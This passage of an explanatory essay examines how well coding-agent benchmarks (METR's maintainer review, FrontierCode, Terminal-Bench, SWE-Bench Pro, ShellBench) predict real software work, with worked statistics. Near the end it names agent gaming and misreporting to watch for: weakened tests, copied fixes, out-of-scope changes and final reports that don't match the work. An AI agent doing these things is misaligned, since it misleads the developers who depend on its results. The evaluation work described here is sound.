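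The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests had rejected good work. The maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. Maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written the patches.

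Reviewers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had really merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated that figure as the best result anyone could expect and adjusted the agents' results accordingly:

adjusted merge rate = share of tasks with an accepted patch ÷ 0.68.

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 58% of tasks and maintainers accept its patch on 23%, a gap of 35 points. Maintainers therefore accept about 40% of the AI patches that pass the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. Dividing the agent's 23% by 0.68 to adjust for the human rate gives a merge rate of 34%, which narrows the gap to 24 points. These gaps are close to the study's averages of 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it.

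The adjustment is reasonable, but it rests on only 47 human patches. With so few, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and the average gap from roughly 15 to 29 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points doesn't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches as code already in their projects, which would make the 68% acceptance rate too high and the adjusted gap too large.

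METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* casts some doubt on this, since it found many tests that reject valid solutions. METR checked 31 failed patches across 27 tasks and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task. But with so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%. If maintainers would accept a tenth of the example agent's failed patches, its gap would shrink from 24 points to 18. The gap is therefore probably real, but its size is much less certain.

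### Why the maintainers said no

Some patches didn't fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Better tests could catch these false passes, so METR's result partly overlaps with Yu and colleagues' finding that stronger tests rejected about a fifth of passing patches. In other cases the patch worked, but the maintainer objected to poor code quality, such as long-winded code or disregard for the project's conventions, which better tests would do little to catch.

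Models with similar test results can differ in code quality. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches in the sample, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

Merge decisions can also hide progress. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches failed only on code quality, while more of Sonnet's failed the tests. This is progress because a programmer would much rather tidy up a working patch than start again from a broken one.

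METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way there, so many of the rejections of human patches must have been over small details. When METR counted every AI patch that reached the 80% level as a success, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. Small details therefore explain some of the AI rejections, but most of the gap remained.

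METR made the review more lenient by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, though projects normally expect tests with a change, and by removing stray debugging files that the agents had left behind. The review was harsher in other ways, because the maintainers had no continuous integration (the automatic checks that projects run on each proposed change) and had to rely on reading the code.

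In METR's study, each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments. A human contributor told to "use the existing helper function" would make the change and resubmit, and an agent could often do the same. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and suggests that better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. The study measures how often an agent's first draft is good enough to merge, which matters more to a company that merges agents' code automatically than to a programmer who reads every change and can ask for another version.

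The results are also dated, because developers have released much stronger models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks were small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average. METR's earlier and much smaller comparison used changes averaging more than 500 lines, which give a reviewer far more to object to.

### Is the gap growing?

METR drew separate trend lines through the five models' test scores and adjusted merge rates. The merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. If this difference is real, test scores increasingly overstate how useful agents are, but the evidence for it is weak.

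The difference in yearly growth between the test score and the merge rate has a standard error of 5.5 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 and includes zero. The result also depends heavily on GPT-5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5 and left the four Claude models, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. The difference also varied by project. On Sphinx, the merge rate rose 21.4 points a year more slowly than the test score, but on scikit-learn it rose 12.1 points a year faster.

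A widening gap between test scores and merge rates doesn't necessarily mean that passing code is getting worse. Suppose the adjusted merge rate is always 58% of the test score. If the test score rises from 40% to 70%, the merge rate rises from 23% to 41%, and the gap grows from 17 points to 29, even though maintainers would accept the same share of passing patches as before.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

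Asking maintainers to read every patch is slow and expensive, so it is hard to repeat for each new model. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, made the FrontierCode benchmark to try to write their judgement down in advance. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the 150 tasks in its first version, based on 36 projects that they maintain (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Each task took more than 40 hours to write. The agent gets a short description of what the maintainer wants and the project's rules on testing and style, and has to work out the rest from the code.

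Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria that Cognition's software checks in several ways.

| What the criterion covers | How the software checks it |
|---|---|
| Whether the change works | Runs the maintainer's hidden tests |
| Whether it works, when solutions can differ a lot | Has a language model adapt the tests to the agent's code, then runs them |
| Whether existing features still work and the code follows mechanical rules | Runs build, test and style commands |
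| Whether the agent's own tests are meaningful | Runs them on the original code, where they should fail |
| Whether the agent changed only what it needed to | Compares the changed files and lines with set limits |
| Whether the code is readable and well designed | Has a language model compare it with a written standard |

An agent that fixes a bug should also write a test that would have caught it. The check on the agent's own tests is to run them on the original code, which still has the bug. A test that passes there can't detect the bug. The check is less informative when the task is to add something new. A test that calls a new function will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there, even if the test checks nothing useful about it.

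The adapted tests address a problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where a good solution could fail because it used a different function name. A language model edits the tests, or sometimes the application code, until the names match. In doing so, the model could accidentally loosen the tests and let wrong patches through, which is the same risk as in Aggarwal and Hu's experiment.

The scope criteria can forbid changes to certain files or limit how many lines a patch adds. A language model can also check finer restrictions, such as whether the agent changed only code inside one function. These criteria penalise an agent for rewriting much of a project to fix one line, whereas most test-based benchmarks would not.

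The maintainer also decides which criteria are blockers. A blocker is a fault that would stop the merge, such as a bug, a serious slowdown or a change to unrelated files. Non-blockers cover things a maintainer would prefer but not insist on, such as tidier naming. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise,

score = weight of the criteria it meets ÷ total weight.

Suppose a rubric has blockers for correct behaviour, existing features and scope, with weights of 4, 2 and 2, and two non-blockers with a weight of 1 each. A patch that misses one non-blocker scores 90%, while a patch that misses only the scope blocker scores zero instead of the 80% that the weights alone would give.

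Cognition also publishes a pass rate, the share of attempts that clear every blocker. On the full set of tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8%, so its passing patches must have earned about 93% of the available weight on average (53.8 ÷ 57.6). It lost about 42 points to failed blockers and only about four to unmet softer preferences. Code quality has a large effect on a FrontierCode score mainly where a maintainer has made it a blocker.

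### The warning message that Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong

One FrontierCode task shows how working code can fail because of a quality problem. The C++ project jsonschema prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent must write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that adds the "warning:" prefix and sends the message to standard error, the channel programs normally use to report problems. It must then use this function for every warning in the project.

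Some warnings are several lines long. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, as in this simplified example:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "The disk is almost full.\n"
              << "Delete some old files.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
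LOG_WARNING() << "The disk is almost full.\n";
std::cerr << "Delete some old files.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, so testing the output won't reveal the difference. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a log file, the first line of each message will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The new function was meant to let people change all warnings in one place, and the agent's version partly defeats that purpose.

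The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. Lu and colleagues are right to object to the code, but zero seems severe. In an ordinary review, the maintainer would leave one comment, and the agent could probably fix the problem in a minute. As in METR's study, the score measures whether the first draft was ready to merge. It is a poor measure of how much work remained, since a patch with this flaw scores the same as one that doesn't compile.

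It is also debatable whether the agent could have known what the maintainer wanted. The instructions said to use the function for every warning message but didn't mention multi-line messages. An experienced C++ programmer would probably have worked it out, but the rubric could also be read more strictly as containing a hidden requirement, like those that made some SWE-bench tasks unfair. Cognition intends agents to infer unstated requirements, and any benchmark that tests this ability will sometimes require agents to infer too much.

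### Scores since June 2026

When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Cognition emphasised the results on Diamond, the benchmark's 50 hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. Opus 4.8 also scored 34.3% on Main, the hardest 100 tasks, and 51.8% on all 150, which implies about 87% on the easiest 50. Because the scores depend so heavily on the choice of tasks, the Diamond results don't show that the best models can hardly ever write code worth merging, and none of these figures is an estimate of how often a model's code is ready to merge in everyday work.

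By September, the best score on Main had risen to 53.3% under a revised version, 1.1. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder benchmark. Its tasks come from 55% more projects than version 1.1's, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Version 2.0 also puts more weight on thoroughness, or how well an agent meets requirements it should infer. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

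| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

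Part of the drop comes from the scoring rule. Version 2.0's tasks have 43% more blockers, and a patch has to clear all of them. If a patch has an independent 95% chance of clearing each blocker, it has a 60% chance of clearing all ten in one task but only a 49% chance of clearing all fourteen in another. Real blockers aren't independent, but adding more of them lowers every score even if the agents write the same code.

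*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives newer results from Anthropic's November launch. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon (41.1%). The comparison with Carbon is uneven because Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at medium.

Fable 5.2 did worse at its highest setting, even though the average cost per task was $44.70, up from $6.72 at the "high" setting. The lower score may be due to chance, or the model may have kept changing things as it kept working, which would lower its score on the scope criteria. Those extra changes would be much less likely to affect a pass rate based only on tests.

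### Does it rank models differently from a test-based benchmark?

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports scores for seven models on both FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 4, and the two rankings are similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.82. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, SWE-2 and Kimi K3 also rank in the same order on FrontierCode 2.0 as on Terminal-Bench 4.0. This agreement suggests that rubrics don't measure something quite separate from what tests measure.

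Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and they range from fairly weak to very strong, which makes agreement more likely. Still, the result supports using pass rates to compare models.

Two benchmarks can rank models similarly but show very different gaps between them. SWE-2 is less than one point behind Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 (50.0% and 50.9%), but scores less than half as high on Terminal-Bench 4 (27.3% and 55.8%). This might mean that SWE-2 writes code that suits maintainers but can't solve the hardest technical problems. The two benchmarks test different things. Cognition points to a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent must build a version of part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, that is at least 5,000 times faster. The task is very hard, but the instructions state the required speed and list the cases the tests will check, so the agent doesn't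 have to guess the requirements.

Buyers can often tell which of two models is better from either kind of benchmark if the gap is large, but a pass rate doesn't measure how much of an agent's work they can merge without changes.

### A rubric is a proxy too

FrontierCode replaces one proxy for quality with another. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes the benchmark as closer to human review than a pass rate, but criticizes it for introducing subjectivity. In METR's human baseline, maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, which suggests that a different maintainer might well have written a different rubric for the same FrontierCode task. A fixed rubric holds every agent to the same standard, but it can't ensure that other maintainers would agree with that standard.

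Code that maintainers merge can also be flawed. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, partly because Cognition repeatedly found unusual cases that the original code handled badly. An AI agent checking the tasks also found a security vulnerability in merged code. Some of the original human changes might therefore fail FrontierCode's blockers, so a score of 49% would be easier to interpret beside a human baseline like METR's.

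The language models that judge style also make mistakes, and the blocker rule magnifies their effect. Suppose a model judges five blockers on a task and wrongly fails 3% of good patches on each. If the errors are independent, about 14% of good patches will score zero. Running each agent five times doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. An agent could lose several points this way if the judge tends to wrongly fail its style.

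Cognition tries to find these problems before it uses a task. The task's writer tries to pass with a lazy, wrong solution, then writes a correct but unusual one to see whether the rubric rejects it. Devin also looks for ways to cheat. The writer must then produce four solutions of different quality, which should receive clearly different scores. This process is more careful than the one behind SWE-bench, which reused the developers' own tests.

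Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement for FrontierCode, which they describe in one place as a lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro's and in another as fewer false positives and false negatives than other leading benchmarks. Their conclusion that FrontierCode gives the most accurate ranking available doesn't follow from either claim, because a benchmark can grade its own tasks very accurately and still have tasks that suit some models better than others.

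Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to prevent contamination, so, as with CursorBench, the public can't look for faulty tasks the way users did with Terminal-Bench 2.0. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page that republishes Cognition's results, labels the benchmark "Not enough info". It also shows that models ran in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, and that each model's score is its best across effort settings. However, version 1.1 does give zero to attempts that used the internet unfairly.

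A less formal alternative is to give models real work and have the people who need the work judge it. Epoch AI tried this with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it sets for its own employees, according to Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Cognition's own model

Cognition has a conflict of interest because it sells a coding agent and trains SWE-2, which it launched in September 2026 with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 as the main result. A company that knows what its rubrics reward could train a model to satisfy them, even without using the actual tasks. Six weeks after the launch, SWE-2 scored 23.9% on version 2.0 and fell from third to sixth among the eight models in the table above, which looks suspicious at first.

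A better test compares SWE-2 with Kimi K3, the model Cognition trained further to make it. If the extra training had mainly taught SWE-2 to satisfy FrontierCode's rubrics, its lead over Kimi K3 should be much larger on that benchmark than on others.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 6.2 |
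| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 |

The gains are similar on all five, including three benchmarks that Cognition didn't write. Kimi K3 also fell by about 26 points between the two versions of FrontierCode, so SWE-2's drop probably reflects the limits of the model it started from. Cognition ran or selected these comparisons itself, and a one-point gain doesn't mean the same amount of improvement on every benchmark. But it also published the new results that made its own model look much worse, and a company using the benchmark purely for marketing would have had good reason to withhold them.

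## Checking whether gains carry over to real work

SWE-2's similar gains on five benchmarks suggest a general improvement, but benchmark gains may not carry over to real work. To find out whether they do, people test agents on new tasks, private code and tasks taken from real use, then measure what happens when developers work with the agents. The checks closest to real work are the slowest, and their results are often the hardest to interpret.

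### New tasks

A simple check is to run the same agents on tasks that didn't exist when their developers were tuning them. If a gain came from quirks of the old tasks, it should mostly disappear on the new ones. Terminal-Bench published scores for six models on both version 2.1 and version 3.0.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Rank | Version 3.0 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 1 | 33.8% | 1 |
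| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 2 | 17.8% | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 3 | 21.1% | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 4 | 20.8% | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 5 | 14.3% | 6 |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 6 | 14.6% | 5 |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings comes from the differences in rank. Their squares add up to 8, so for six models the correlation is

1 − (6 × 8) ÷ (6 × 35) = 0.77.

The two versions rank the models in mostly the same order, but with only six models, two random rankings would agree at least this well about one time in twenty.

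Grok 4.5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra were within 0.9 points of one another on version 2.1. On version 3.0 they are 3.3 points apart, and Grok has gone from first of the three to last. This doesn't show that Grok was overfitted to the old tasks, because a lead of less than a point was never good evidence that it was ahead, and even the 3.3-point gap could be partly luck. Rankings based on larger differences changed less. Fable 5 stayed first, and Luna and Sonnet 5 stayed in the bottom two.

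The gap between the highest and lowest scores also grew, from about 9 points to almost 20, because the models already solved most of the older tasks. For example, if all six models solved the same 65 of the 89 tasks every time, their ranking would depend only on the other 24.

This check can miss overfitting to the benchmark's general style. The new tasks come from the same team and use the same format, and reviewers again chose them for being hard and easy to check, so a harness tuned to those features would keep its advantage. New tasks also take a lot of work to produce. More than 100 people wrote or reviewed tasks for version 3.0, which has 74 tasks. Developers can start tuning to a benchmark once it is public.

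### Private code

Testing on code that has never been public avoids some of these problems, because a model is unlikely to have seen the code in training and can't find the fix online. Companies usually quote scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, but the benchmark also has 276 tasks from 18 private start-up codebases. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the private ones. The gap was larger for GPT-5, which scored 23.1% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones.

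Morph (2026), which sells models and tools for coding agents, copied newer results from Scale's leaderboards. Four models ran in the same harness on both sets.

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

A drop doesn't prove contamination, because the private tasks may be harder. But harder tasks would probably lower similar models' scores by similar amounts, so uneven drops are more informative. GPT-5.4 lost about 11 points more than Opus 4.6 and went from well ahead of it to slightly behind. However, the private scores have margins of error of about six points either way. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two drops has a margin of about 10 points, so the 11-point difference is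 barely larger than chance could easily explain.

Older entries can mislead anyone comparing the two leaderboards. The leaderboards now show GPT-5 at 41.8% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, a drop of 27 points. The drop was eight points in the 2025 comparison. The higher public score probably comes from a later run with looser limits or more effort that was not repeated on the private tasks.

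Scale also withholds 858 tasks from other open-source projects. These would test for overfitting better than the start-ups' code, because they differ from the public tasks only in being unreleased. Scale doesn't plan to include results on them in its leaderboards.

As with FrontierCode, outsiders can't check the private tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public ones were broken, and Scale built the private ones by the same process. Morph tells buyers with private code that the private score "predicts your experience". That is too confident, because the private tasks come from eighteen start-ups' codebases, which may have little in common with a bank's.

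CursorBench tasks are closer to the way developers ask for help. Cursor traces its engineers' committed code back to the request an agent received, then uses the request as the task and the code as the reference solution (Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*). The requests are short and often vague. Anthropic's customer profile *Working at the frontier* describes one that consists of an error report and the word "fix". Cursor replaces tasks every few months as its engineers' habits change.

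Tracing committed code backwards may leave out many of the requests that agents handle worst. If an agent handled a request so badly that the engineer gave up, there may be no committed code to trace. The tasks also reflect the work of one company that makes a code editor, although Epoch AI lists planning, code review and bug finding among them as well as editing.

### Tasks taken from real use

*TerminalWorld* builds its tasks from terminal sessions that developers recorded and shared on a public website, asciinema. Its software filtered 80,870 recordings down to 9,492. A language model then inferred each developer's goal and wrote an instruction and a reference solution. An AI agent rebuilt the necessary software in a container and wrote the tests. A task was kept only if its tests passed the reference solution and failed both an untouched container and incomplete versions of the solution.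 Checking incomplete versions guards against some of the false passes that weak tests allow.

This left 1,530 tasks. Three researchers read a sample of 150 and judged 91% faithful to the original recording. They and their colleagues also checked a separate set of 200 tasks by hand. The best of eight models on that set, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 62.5%.

TerminalWorld reports a correlation of only 0.20 between the eight models' scores on these 200 tasks and their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and concludes that Terminal-Bench is a weak guide to real terminal work. The evidence for this is poor, because the Terminal-Bench scores came from the models' developers, who used various harnesses and settings. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench in Codex at a very high effort setting, but its 53.5% on the 200 tasks came from a run in Terminus 2 at medium effort.

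Leaving out GPT-5.5 raises the correlation to 0.57. For the five models that ran in Terminus 2 on both benchmarks, it is 0.49. These figures are also very uncertain. With eight models, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study doesn't show whether Terminal-Bench scores predict TerminalWorld scores well, badly or not at all.

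The failures are more informative than the correlation. In 55% of them, the agent never used a specialised tool that appeared in the reference solution. In one task that needed a file in DjVu, a format for scanned documents, the agent spent 56 steps trying to assemble the file by hand, although programs for making one were already installed. An engineer would want to know about this kind of weakness, but Terminal-Bench would probably miss much of it, since 91% of the commands in TerminalWorld's reference solutions don't appear in Terminal-Bench's.

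The recordings only partly reflect real work. Most are planned demonstrations without the false starts of ordinary work, and the researchers removed sessions that used text editors, Windows or proprietary software. Claude models also wrote the instructions, solutions and tests, which may have helped Claude Opus 4.7.

Developers wrote ShellBench's 100 tasks based on groups of similar requests, drawn from more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. Each task comes with a folder of realistic and sometimes contradictory files. Most tasks are errands such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill, and only ten are graded by running code, so ShellBench tests whether ability carries over to quite different work.

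A larger study in December 2026, *ShellBench* by Koc and colleagues, covered 19 models and 84,600 attempts. The typical gap between the best and worst model in a harness was 48 points, compared with eight points between the best and worst harness for a model. Among the five best models, however, the two gaps were about the same size (7.9 and 9.6 points), so a buyer choosing among the leading models has as much reason to compare harnesses as to compare models. Across the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, a harness called Pi now ranks first, and OpenClaw, which came first in November, ranks third.

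Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 6.6 points on the official Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard but trails it by 15.5 points on ShellBench (47.0% to 62.5%). The scores can both be right, since an agent can be better at technical puzzles and worse at sorting receipts. Part of the reversal may also come from the grading. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged most of the tasks, and an agent can fail a task over a single missing detail. In 846 attempts at a task that involved choosing a restaurant, agents chose the right one 828 times but passed only 220 times, mostly because they hadn't named the files they relied on.

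Repeated attempts also matter on real-world tasks. In ShellBench's first set of results, GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three tries but only 48.8% all three times (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). The judge scored each attempt only once, so some of this inconsistency may come from the scoring.

A model can score high on coding tasks and low on whole jobs. On Scale Labs' leaderboards, Fable 5.1 passes 99.1% of SWE-Bench Pro V2 but scores 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on many kinds of paid remote work. The gap is a good reason not to read 99% as the share of a programmer's job that the model can do, but it doesn't measure how far the coding score is inflated, because much of the work in the index isn't coding.

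### Trials with working developers

All the tests so far leave out the person using the agent. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most small enough to finish in an hour or two. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

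Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. METR (2025) considered people's poor estimates of their own speed a much more robust finding than the slowdown. This is a problem for any company that picks an agent by asking its staff which one makes them faster.

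The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. In a follow-up with late-2025 tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both include zero.

METR thinks the true time savings may be much larger, because some developers and tasks never entered the trial. Developers who rely on AI are reluctant to do half their work without it. Even in the first trial, one participant held back important or daunting tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. This problem gets worse as agents become more useful, and METR is changing the design of its study.

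Earlier field experiments with more participants found a different result. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three, with 4,867 developers in total, in which access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. Less experienced developers gained more. These results don't necessarily contradict METR's, because METR's participants were experts on their own code. The field experiments also counted completed tasks instead of timing them, and a developer can complete more tasks by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

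A trial of this kind gives the best evidence on whether an agent helps people at all, but it is too imprecise and slow for choosing between two good agents. METR's first estimate, based on 246 tasks, had a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Narrowing that to five points would take more than 3,000 tasks if the results varied as much, and both agents would probably be out of date by the time the trial ended.

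### Data from everyday use

A company that already uses agents can record how many of the agents' changes developers accept, how many they later revert, and how many cause defects, all without setting up an experiment. METR (2026) notes that data from broad deployment are plentiful and fairly cheap and cover many kinds of task, but suffer from selection effects.

Suppose developers give agent J mostly easy tasks and agent K mostly hard ones.

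| | Agent J | Agent K |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard tasks accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| All tasks accepted | 82% | 63% |

K does better on both kinds of task, but its overall acceptance rate is 19 points lower because developers trust it with harder work. A company that compared only the overall rates in the bottom row would drop the better agent.

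Acceptance also depends on the reviewer. A tired programmer may accept code that a careful one would send back, and agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is named for this imbalance and studies a company that told its staff to double their output.

Reverts and defects are closer to what users care about, but they are rare and slow to appear. If developers revert 4% of one agent's changes and 3% of another's, a company needs about 5,300 merged changes from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some defects take months to surface, and people may disagree about which change caused them.

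Random assignment solves the problem of unequal tasks. Cursor randomly assigns its users' requests to different versions of its agent and compares the results. In one experiment, it removed a tool that searches code by meaning and found that the tool mattered most for questions about large codebases. Jain writes that such experiments also catch changes that satisfy an automatic grader but make the agent worse to use.

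Jain also reports that CursorBench's rankings match Cursor's live results more closely than public benchmark rankings do. Buyers need this kind of evidence because it compares benchmark scores directly with what happens in use. But Cursor describes the live measures only as "interaction and output quality signals", and outsiders can't verify the claim. Live measures are also proxies, since a user who stops asking for corrections may be satisfied or may have given up.

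### The case that gains do carry over

Models that do well on one coding benchmark usually do well on others. Morph lists company-reported scores for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and for the ten models on both lists, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.97. Much of that correlation presumably reflects general ability, but shared weaknesses may also raise it, because the two benchmarks are built alike and an agent with internet access can look up the fix on either one. The correlation between FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4 is lower, at 0.82, but it is stronger evidence of general ability because those benchmarks grade different things in different ways.

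Correlations also look stronger when the models differ a lot, but a buyer is usually choosing between models that perform similarly. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0 have a Pearson correlation of 0.94 across all six models, which falls to 0.84 without Fable 5. Benchmarks can therefore track years of progress well and still be unreliable for choosing between this month's two best agents.

Gains on private code are stronger evidence of real progress, because memorised fixes are an unlikely explanation when the code was never published. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's private tasks rose from 17.8% in 2025 to 51.5% by September 2026, which is too large a rise to be luck. Some of it may be due to a different harness and looser limits, since GPT-5's public score went from 23.1% to 41.8% without any change of model. METR's two trials also suggest real progress. AI slowed the returning developers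 down in the first trial but probably sped them up in the second, over a period when benchmark scores were climbing quickly.

Agents have also completed large projects outside any benchmark. In 2026, they rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in Rust. This shows that agents can manage more than small, tidy tasks, but not how often such projects succeed, because companies rarely announce the rewrites they abandon. A rewrite is also a favourable case, since the old program shows what the new one should do and developers can settle most questions about correctness by comparing the two. A team asking an agent to design a new payment system has no existing program to compare it with.

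### Choosing between two agents

A team that wants to know which agent suits its work can run its own small benchmark. Suppose it is choosing between agents L and M and would switch if the share of changes it can merge rose by 10 percentage points.

The team should start by listing the tasks it finished in the past few months and drawing from them at random. If people pick tasks that seem suitable for an agent, they will repeat the selection problem in METR's trials. The team then restores the code to its state before each task, removes the later history and gives the agents the original request, however vague. It can drop a task that no longer runs, but should do so before seeing how either agent performs. Tuning prompts or settings requires separate tasks.

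Both agents should attempt the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty partly cancel out. The number of tasks needed is then about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (2*B*(1 − *r*) + 2*W* ÷ *t*) ÷ *d*².

Here *d* is the difference to detect, *t* is the number of trials per task for each agent, and *r* is the correlation between the two agents' success rates across tasks. As in the calculation for Terminal-Bench 4.0, *B* is the variance of success rates between tasks and *W* is the average variance of a single trial. With the values from that calculation (*B* = 0.139, *W* = 0.083) and *r* = 0.7, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference requires the following:

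| Trials per task for each agent | Tasks | Total trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 392 |
| 3 | 109 | 654 |
| 5 | 92 | 920 |

If L and M each attempted different tasks, the team would need about 350 tasks for each agent, with one trial per task. A test on 30 shared tasks with three trials each, which is closer to what most teams would be willing to run, can reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more. A pilot of 20 or 30 tasks is still worth running first because it gives the team its own values for *B*, *W* and *r*.

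The two agents also need the same computers, time limit, internet access and spending cap. If the team is comparing models, it should run both in the same harness. In tests by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus 2 and 50.7% in Codex, a bigger difference than the one the team is looking for. If the team is comparing finished products, it should run each in the harness staff would use, though it won't learn whether the model or the harness caused any difference.

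Suppose the team runs two agents on 109 tasks, with three trials per task. Tests can grade all 654 results, but people can't reasonably review that many, so the team randomly picks one trial per task from each agent. That leaves 218 changes, or about 55 hours of work at 15 minutes each. The team removes anything that identifies the agent, shuffles the changes and, as METR did, mixes in some written by colleagues to find out how strict the reviewers are. Two people should independently review some of the same changes, because the result isn't very useful if it depends on who did the reviewing.

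With one reviewed trial per task, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so the review can reliably detect only a gap of about 13. Detecting a 10-point gap in merge decisions would take all 196 tasks and nearly twice as much reviewing. The tests on all three trials are more precise, with a margin of about 7 points, but they measure something less useful than merge decisions. The team should decide in advance which result counts.

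The team should also read trajectories before trusting either agent's results. A good start is a random sample of each agent's passes and failures, plus any pass on a task that everyone thought was very hard. Reviewers should look for copied fixes, weakened tests, changes outside the task and final reports that don't match what the agent did. If an agent fails because the password for an internal server was missing, that is the team's mistake, and the team should fix it and rerun both agents on the task.

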